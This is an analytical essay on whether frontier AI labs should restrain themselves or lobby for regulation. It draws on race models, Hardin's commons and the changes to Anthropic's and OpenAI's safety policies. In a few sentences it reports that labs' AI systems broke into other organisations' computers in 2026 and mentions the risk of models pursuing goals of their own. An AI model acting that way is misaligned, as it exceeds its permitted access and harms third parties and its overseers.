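# Whether AI Labs Worried About Existential Risk Should Lobby for Regulation or Restrain Themselves Alone

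## The argument that firms in a badly regulated industry should lobby for better rules

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned that such systems could one day kill or disempower humanity. They keep building them, in competition and under laws that some of their own leaders call inadequate. A worried company can restrain itself, for instance by delaying a model or paying for safeguards that its rivals skip. It can also lobby governments for rules that would bind its rivals too. People who work at these companies, study them or campaign against them disagree about which it should do, and about whether doing one excuses it from the other.

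A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The labs and their warnings

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. That year Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2023 statement, collected in *AI labs' statements on governance* (2023), the company called for "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts" on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

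Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has since presented itself as the lab that takes safety most seriously. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Some of his staff sound more alarmed. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* covers the September 2026 departure of a researcher named Coxon, who warned of superhuman systems that would soon be able to "hack anything".

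In May 2023, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, along with Altman and Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed them to very little. As The Lead's *Are Artificial Intelligence execs more worried about an AI apocalypse* pointed out, the signatories did not assert that AI was already an existential risk or that it would certainly become one.

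In March 2023, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed an open letter asking every lab to pause its most powerful training runs for six months. Four months later he announced his own lab, xAI. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Meta is the outlier among the large American developers. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, ridiculed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train strong models, largely beyond the reach of American law.

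By July 2026 the heads of the leading labs were converging on calls for regulation. Altman, for example, proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) remarked that the people lobbying hardest for rules also had the most money, the most computing power and the most to lose from a slowdown.

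### The argument and its terms

The argument for judging labs by their lobbying came up in a 2025 online dispute over whether Anthropic had served or betrayed the cause its founders professed. It holds, roughly, that a business in a badly regulated industry can do good only by lobbying for better regulation. On this view, activists who demand that a single business do the right thing are asking it to lose its market, close down and dismiss its staff, which would leave the problem almost as bad as before. They should press the government instead. The argument applies to every badly regulated industry, but more to AI than to most, because doing the right thing in AI is so hard to reconcile with staying in business. A lab should therefore be judged mainly by whether it pushes the government towards regulation or away from it.

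Anthropic did only moderately well on that test. It seemed friendlier to regulation than its rivals, but showed less urgency than one would expect of a company that fears extinction. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) gives a similar assessment, rating Anthropic's recommendations as better for safety than other companies', "despite not including real regulation".

For this argument, an industry is misregulated if its rules are so weak, misdirected or harmful that lawful competition causes serious harm. Before governments phased out leaded petrol, for example, refiners could legally sell it, and a refiner that gave it up alone had a more expensive fuel to sell.

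Unilateral self-restraint is a costly precaution that a firm takes whether or not its competitors do the same. The term excludes a safety test that a lab would run anyway because customers expect it, since the test adds no cost. It also excludes a promise to pause if named competitors also pause, because that commitment is conditional.

Lobbying is any attempt by a firm to change law or its enforcement, including meetings, testimony, public endorsements and political spending. Firms can lobby for stricter or looser rules, and one company can do both within weeks. The Lead reported that in the spring the extinction statement was published, Altman said OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if its rules were too strict.

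### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, gave this reasoning its best-known form in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 *Science* essay on population growth. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while everyone who uses the land shares the damage from overgrazing.

Suppose ten herdsmen can each add an animal that earns its owner 1 and does 3 in damage, which all ten share equally. A herdsman who adds one bears only 0.3 in damage and comes out 0.7 ahead, so he adds it. But if all ten do this, each earns 1 and bears ten shares of 0.3, which leaves him 2 worse off than if nobody had added an animal.

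Hardin then argued that appeals to conscience make matters worse over time. People who ignore a plea for smaller families have more children than those who heed it, and they pass on, by heredity or upbringing, whatever made them ignore it. The share of people who would heed the plea therefore shrinks. He thought the same was true of any commons. He also thought such appeals do psychological harm, because people who hear one suspect that others will condemn them if they refuse and think them simpletons if they comply. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and taxes were one of his examples. Few people would pay them voluntarily, but most put up with a system that makes everyone pay.

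Among companies, the selection works through money. A lab that delays a model loses revenue it could have spent on chips and researchers, and less scrupulous labs take its market share. The industry as a whole becomes less careful, even if nobody in it starts to care less about safety.

The analogy doesn't show that unilateral restraint is useless, however. A herdsman who keeps his extra animal at home loses 0.7 but spares the other nine a total of 2.7. Hardin's arithmetic shows only that restraint leaves whoever practises it worse off. To conclude that it is also useless, one must assume that another herdsman would promptly add an animal in its place, and whether that happens depends on the particular market.

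The damage differs too, because overgrazing reduces each herdsman's income, whereas extinction would kill a lab's owners and employees along with everyone else. A lab that believed its own warnings would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back if doing so lowered the risk, which again depends largely on whether competitors would do the work it gave up.

The mutual agreement doesn't have to come from a legislature, either. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures that their users had maintained for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. Her successful cases had clear membership and users who could watch one another. Frontier labs are few enough that clear membership looks achievable, but much of a lab's work happens inside its own data centres, where other labs can't easily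 observe it.

### Four premises

Put in order, the argument rests on these premises:

1. Competition punishes the firm that restrains itself.
2. The harm continues almost unchanged without that firm.
3. A rule that binds every firm removes the competitive penalty.
4. A firm can make a good rule more likely.

Each of them could be false while the others are true, and different evidence would refute each.

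The claim that firms are punished for restraint would fail if they took costly precautions and kept their customers, investors and staff. That could happen where buyers will pay for safety, as a hospital or a bank might, or where sought-after researchers prefer a careful employer. The size of the penalty matters as much as its existence. A firm has a far stronger defence for refusing to restrain itself if restraint would bankrupt it, as in the 2025 version, than if it would lose only a few weeks' lead and some revenue.

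Whether the harm continues depends on displacement, the share of a restrained firm's lost output that competitors supply instead. If a lab withholds 100 units of risky activity and its competitors supply 95, displacement is 95 percent and the lab's restraint has removed 5 units. The premise that the harm continues fails if displacement turns out to be much lower, or if the restrained firm was the one setting the pace. Critics of Anthropic's founders say they were setting the pace at OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying those models, but Google did not fully commit to chatbots until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On this account, restraint at OpenAI in 2019 might have delayed AI development by years. Defenders answer that chips would have kept improving in the meantime,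 so progress would have been faster once it began. There is no way to test which side is right. Even if the critics are right about 2019, OpenAI was then a leader with few imitators, while a lab today has several rivals close behind it.

A common rule removes the competitive penalty for restraint only to the extent that it reaches the industry's risky activity and firms comply with it. If firms that obeyed such a rule kept losing business to firms that evaded it or operated abroad, that would be evidence against the claim that it removes the penalty. The argument also overlooks that a rule can put firms on equal terms without reducing the danger. A law that only required every lab to publish a safety document would put no lab at a disadvantage and might leave the risk unchanged.

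The premise about influence requires that a firm can change the law and that it will change it for the better. People who want safety-minded companies at the frontier often argue that regulators listen to a major developer more readily than to activists. Cases in which a lab's support changed no votes, or in which rival spending cancelled it out, would count against the premise. So would cases in which a lab changed a bill but weakened it or tilted it towards the lab's own interest. Altman's certification scheme raises that last worry. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Some sceptics doubt that labs have this influence at all, and would rather bet on safety techniques cheap enough for every lab to adopt than on out-lobbying an industry that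 raises hundreds of billions of dollars.

This argument assumes that AI is badly regulated now and that people can recognise a better rule. Many in Silicon Valley would disagree. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* places the "accelerationists" at one end of the debate. They want AI's capabilities to grow as fast as possible without government meddling, and they think a lab that lobbies for strict rules is doing damage. According to the same article, even leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how to balance safety against speed, so two worried labs could sincerely lobby for conflicting laws.

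### Three readings of "the only way to do good"

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to decide what follows from them. Lobbying might be the firm's only good option, its most effective one, or a duty in addition to restraint.

Taken literally, the claim that nothing else does any good is false, because a lab that publishes a safety method does some good if its competitors adopt it, even without any change in the law. One participant in the 2025 dispute defended such work on the grounds that more than $600 billion a year was going into AI and less than $0.2 billion into safety, so doubling the safety effort was feasible but noticeably reducing other AI spending was not.

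Restraint cannot be worthless on this reading either, because "almost as bad" implies a small improvement, and even a small reduction in the risk of extinction matters a great deal. If the risk is 10 percent and one lab's restraint cuts it by a hundredth, to 9.9 percent, that saves eight million lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people. These numbers are hypothetical and don't establish what restraint actually achieves, but they illustrate why, when the harm is this large, leaving the risk "almost unchanged" is a poor reason to call an act futile.

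The claim that lobbying is the *most effective* act is more plausible, and it needs numbers. Let R be the reduction in risk if the whole industry took some precaution. A firm with a share s of the risky activity, facing displacement d, achieves s × (1 − d) × R by taking the precaution alone, if risk falls in proportion to activity. If its lobbying raises the probability of a binding rule by p, and the rule has coverage c, lobbying achieves p × c × R in expectation. Lobbying does more good when

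p × c > s × (1 − d).

If a firm accounts for a quarter of the activity, rivals replace 90 percent of whatever it gives up, and a rule would cover 80 percent of the activity, then lobbying does more than unilateral restraint if it raises the chance of the rule by a little over 3 percentage points. A large company might manage that. If rivals replace only 50 percent, the threshold rises to nearly 16 points, which is a lot to expect from one company's lobbying. These inputs are guesses, and the comparison leaves out what each course costs. But it shows how the disagreement depends on displacement, since people who think rivals replace nearly everything will favour lobbying even if it seldom works, while those who think rivals replace half will first want evidence of real influence.

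The remaining reading depends on the cost that the formula omits. Endorsing a bill usually costs a firm much less than withholding a product, so a firm that finds lobbying the better use of its effort may well have effort left over. The four premises are consistent with a firm campaigning for a rule and following it before it passes. At most, they show that nobody should expect a firm to do so if it would ruin the firm.

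How one judges a lab depends on which reading one accepts. If lobbying is the only good act available, a lab that supports strong bills has done all that anyone can ask, whatever it builds in the meantime. If labs should also restrain themselves, that lab still has to explain why it does not already follow the rule it is asking for. Facts about markets and legislatures can help decide between the readings but cannot settle the question, because the answer depends partly on what a lab owes when it contributes to a collective harm but its own part makes little difference.

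## What competition does to a firm that restrains itself

How much risk a lab removes by restraining itself depends largely on displacement, the share of its lost business that goes to rivals. It also depends on how much business the lab loses and how careless its rivals are.

### How much risk one firm can remove

Suppose every firm in an industry is careless and the industry as a whole poses a risk u. A firm with a share q of the output contributes qu. If careful firms produced all the output, the industry would pose a lower risk, c. Now suppose that firm alone adopts the precaution and loses a fraction L of its output. The displacement, D, is the fraction of this lost output that its competitors supply while remaining careless.

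The firm still makes q(1 − L), which contributes q(1 − L)c to total risk. Its rivals' extra output, qLD, contributes qLDu. Subtracting both from the original qu gives the fall in total risk:

q[u − (1 − L)c − D·L·u].

Suppose q = 0.25, u = 1 percent, c = 0.2 percent, L = 0.6 and D = 1. Before taking the precaution, the firm contributed 0.25 percentage points of risk. Its remaining output, a tenth of the industry's, now contributes 0.02 points, and the business it lost to rivals contributes 0.15 points. The firm has given up 60 percent of its output, and total risk has fallen by 8 percent, from 1 percent to 0.92 percent. If the precaution drives the firm out of the market and rivals replace all of its output (L = 1, D = 1), risk stays at 1 percent.

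The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as q[(1 − L)(u − c) + L(1 − D)u]. The first term covers output that the firm keeps and now produces carefully, and the second covers output that nobody produces any more. With q, u and c as before, total risk after one firm's restraint is:

| Output the firm loses (L) | Rivals replace all of it | Rivals replace half | Rivals replace none |
|---|---|---|---|
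| 0% | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 0.815% | 0.79% |
| 60% | 0.92% | 0.845% | 0.77% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 0.875% | 0.75% |

If rivals replace all the business a careful firm loses, each further loss undoes some of the good its restraint does, but if they replace none of it, each loss makes the world slightly safer. Losing business changes from helping safety to harming it when D equals c/u, which is 20 percent here. So a careful firm's commercial failure is bad for safety only if enough of its customers move to careless firms.

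A firm acting alone can sometimes reduce risk more with a mild precaution than with a strict one. Under full displacement, a mild precaution that halves the firm's risk per unit and reduces its output by 5 percent lowers total risk to 0.88 percent. The stricter precaution cuts the firm's risk per unit by four-fifths but lowers total risk only to 0.92 percent, because the firm loses most of its customers.

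Restraint can do harm if the firm's business goes to rivals that are more careless than the firm was before it held back. In the first example, restraint raises total risk once the rivals' risk per unit exceeds about 1.53 percent. A lab that thinks its competitors are reckless can therefore argue that staying in the market is safer. But several labs can each believe that the others are more reckless, and they cannot all be right.

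The formula makes risk proportional to output, which suits a polluting factory better than a frontier lab, where a single very capable system might account for most of the danger. It also assumes that rivals do not change how careful they are when one firm restrains itself. A race model drops both assumptions.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

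A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model to show that when μ is higher, a firm is likely to sacrifice a smaller proportion of its score for a given level of safety.

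Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

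s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens to a team that ignores these incentives, but it can be calculated from their assumptions. If μ and e stay at 1 and one of two teams chooses complete safety while its rival stays at 0.5, the careful team is in the position of a herdsman who restrains himself in Hardin's pasture. Its chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 percent, its expected payoff halves, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

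If the rival instead knows about the commitment and believes it, the rival no longer has to cut so many corners to win. Its own best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster drops to 12 percent. The careful team wins a third of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.33, up from 0.25 when it raced. With five teams, this benefit nearly disappears because the other four still race one another. The careful team almost never wins, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to about 75 percent.

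### The number of rivals and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

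Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

Knowledge of capabilities also made the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take chances, and so does one that finds a competitor just behind it. Later work limits this result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and finds that disclosure makes them compete less if they discover they are far apart, and harder if they discover they are close. *Industrial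 Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that public knowledge of capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The original paper is therefore weak grounds for a lab to keep its progress secret.

The finding about the number of firms has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to any disaster a rival may cause.

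Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the competitive pressure. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to devote to research during a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The lab that reaches the end of the takeoff first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

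In this model, a lab racing two others accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 points of that threshold. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only its own third of the shared danger, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize. The threshold is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four.

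These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and the 7.5 points follow from that choice. The model also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A lab demands less added safety in return for a month's delay when the technology is less dangerous. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the required gain with three labs drops to 1.7 points.

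### When restraint survives

A careful firm can keep its market position if customers pay enough extra. If it loses a fraction L of its output, it needs a price premium of L/(1 − L) to keep its revenue the same, which is 25 percent when it loses a fifth of its output and 150 percent when it loses three-fifths. A hospital or bank that wants a reliable system could conceivably pay 25 percent more. But such customers are paying for safety that benefits them directly, such as fewer errors and leaks. A lower risk of extinction benefits everyone, including the customers of careless firms, so few buyers have a commercial reason to pay for it.

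A lab can also offset the penalty if its caution attracts better researchers. In the race model, a gain in capability makes up for an equal amount of safety, so hiring better researchers lets the lab take more care without falling behind. But if the most safety-minded researchers all gather at one lab, the labs they leave may become more careless.

A lead over rivals is the most direct protection for a firm that restrains itself. When all capabilities are public, the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can choose a safety level of Δ/e and still win, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.3, and halving the enmity doubles that to 0.6. Similarly, a lab that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra testing and still release first, but the delay uses up its lead. A lab that is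 level with its nearest rival has no spare time for extra testing, however worried it is.

Displacement is low when rivals cannot easily serve the customers that a restrained firm turns away. Rivals may lack chips, or their products may be poor substitutes. Both obstacles tend to weaken with time, since rivals can build data centres and copy features. They may also buy the chips that the restrained firm left on the market. A pause of a few weeks could therefore cause much less displacement than a permanent withdrawal, though it also removes less risk.

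Firms can keep inexpensive precautions without any of this help. In the first row of the table on displacement, the firm loses no output and risk falls to 0.80 percent whatever its rivals do, so competition is no excuse for skipping such measures. In the race studied in *To regulate or not* (2019), however, safe developers move more slowly than unsafe ones as well as bearing an extra expense. If a project takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, a developer moving one and a half times as fast finishes in 67. A rich lab can absorb the expense of a large safety team more easily than a delay of that length, so labs are more likely to keep precautions that run alongside development than those that hold it up.

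### When the leading lab sets the pace

So far the restrained firm has removed only risk that it caused itself, but a leader may also influence other firms. Suppose the lab in the first example led its industry, and its restraint caused the other firms to cut the 0.90 percentage points of risk they now pose between them by a tenth. That would remove 0.09 points, slightly more than the 0.08 points the lab removes directly, and total risk would fall to 0.83 percent.

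If a leading lab slows down, its followers might slow too because they have less to copy. A leader's releases show them which methods work and persuade investors to pay for imitations, as happened after ChatGPT. Gan worked out the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities and all of them advance together. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to the danger at every lab's frontier, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so they keep part of their head start, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

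Followers might also feel less pressure to take risks when the leader is not pulling away. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a stylised game are very different from executives who answer to investors, but the result suggests that a leader's speed can make followers less careful.

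The opposite response is just as easy to imagine, since a leader that slows gives its followers a chance to take first place. If the second lab is four months behind and keeps its speed, a twelve-month pause by the leader holds back the frontier for four months, and then the second lab takes the lead. The dispute over OpenAI's conduct in 2019 therefore depends on how far behind its imitators were.

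*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a further reason for caution, based on a model of rival states. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that let the laggard catch up could therefore cause it to use the technology sooner.

In Gan's model, when one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. That is still a large effect for one company, and it does not fit the claim that the problem would be almost as bad without that company. But most of the effect comes from the assumption that each lab accounts for a third of the hazard whenever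 all three work at the same pace, and that nobody takes over the restrained lab's share. Even if the other two had not slowed, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent.

Gan found that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for leadership is more than N(N − 2) times the value each surviving lab keeps whether or not it leads, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 3 times that value for three labs and 15 times for five.

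A leader also has to consider what its rival will do after catching up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities become dangerous when they exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. Even in the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so a leader that slows gives up its lead. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain permanent restraint. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a leader whose rival never slows gains from a brief period of safety.

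Between these extremes, racing and restraint can each be self-sustaining. In one of the economists' examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing too, and 0.3396 if it first slows down until the rival catches up. Slowing down first therefore lowers its earnings by only about 1.5 percent. Two firms that start level and permanently keep pace with safety would each earn more, 0.40, but neither can reach that outcome by slowing down alone.

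In January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks and models a race in which stopping is irreversible. Once the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can immediately see what the other does and trusts the other to be rational, the race ends at a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

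If each firm is slow to detect that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because the news arrives too late. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. Faster detection usually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first, since it will soon know whether the other has. At moderate levels of trust, this incentive to wait can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once.

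## What happened when AI labs restrained themselves

In the race models, a firm's willingness to stop depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back whenever its own safeguards fell short, seemingly regardless of what its rivals did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it could not count on other labs to do the same. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their work, mostly after their systems broke into other organisations' computers.

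### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, centered on a promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic defined these levels, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards each would need against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

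*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, traces the wording of an exception to Anthropic's restrictions on itself. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The condition became much easier to meet in October 2024, when Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

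From 2024, the promise was formally conditional on what competitors did, but many people did not read it that way. One critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to break them.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this policy, but it did make smaller sacrifices. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, believes that without the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse. He acknowledged that more than nine months after switching on the safeguards,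 Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the next threshold in the company's policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Had the model reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The company added that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that had a single, higher threshold for automated research.

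### Version 3.0 and the competitor clauses

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For AI that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and extend them to more uses. It recommends that the industry protect such AI with security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic will promote that standard but does not promise to meet it alone.

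Anthropic combined the first two premises of the argument for lobbying. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a forecast about competition, which it had not tested by pausing.

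Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors are careful or far behind. Both policies depend on what competitors do, but only the old one kept strong safeguards in place when Anthropic could not tell what they were doing.

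An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three conditional commitments:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
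| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose three labs have highly capable models, and two of them can show that the risk is contained while the third cannot. Anthropic has no lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second does not apply either, because it requires every competitor to be careful. One careless lab therefore releases Anthropic from any promise to delay, and Anthropic expects a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and that lack of information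 releases it too.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the non-profit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That alone might not meet the definition, because Anthropic specified in July that progress must be faster than it was before. An estimate that work would be half as fast without AI does not count if the overall pace has not changed.

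Anthropic has other obligations even when nothing in the table applies. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it thinks AI systems such as its own are imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

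### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies. He had wanted them to push companies into doing safety work, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought they did this best when the target was ambitious but achievable, as making models hard to misuse had been. Protecting models from the best-resourced states did not fit that description, because Anthropic expected to need that protection within about two years and could not have it by then without pausing, perhaps for years.

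He also argued that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. If finding a model dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to find it safe. A company that can continue after admitting to a high risk is more likely to admit it, but the drawback is that it may continue despite the risk.

Karnofsky said that if a leading company paused unilaterally, some companies close behind would use the opportunity to recruit and raise money, and politicians who did not yet see the danger would think the paused company deluded. He compared the leader to a player in a strong position, whose offer of a draw is more credible than one from a player who is losing. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he doubted that anyone could specify in advance when it would be right.

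Critics replied that the promise to stop had been the point of the policy, and that some people had chosen careers because of it. They argued that a company was never committed if it can rewrite a commitment that becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes, and that he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on the promise.

Another critic objected to the idea that some labs are cautious by nature and should therefore stay in front, arguing that a lab that speeds up to match a reckless competitor is no longer acting cautiously, whatever its intentions. The objection has force, because a careful firm's survival reduces risk only while it stays more careful than its rivals. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards while dropping promises about future ones.

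Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought that under the old promise, releasing an unsafe model would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more, and that a pause would have been a credible alarm, unlike a published report. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They thought Anthropic could still have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, with relatively little burden.

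In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he still makes one promise, in parentheses, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi found no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. The promise is also hard for outsiders to check because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

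### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI kept its demanding requirements but reserved the right to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

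OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's 2024 policy than to Anthropic's current one. OpenAI has to publicly justify lowering its standard, whereas Anthropic now has to raise its standard only if it has good evidence about competitors. But OpenAI's promise to stay safer than a competitor means little if that competitor has hardly any safeguards.

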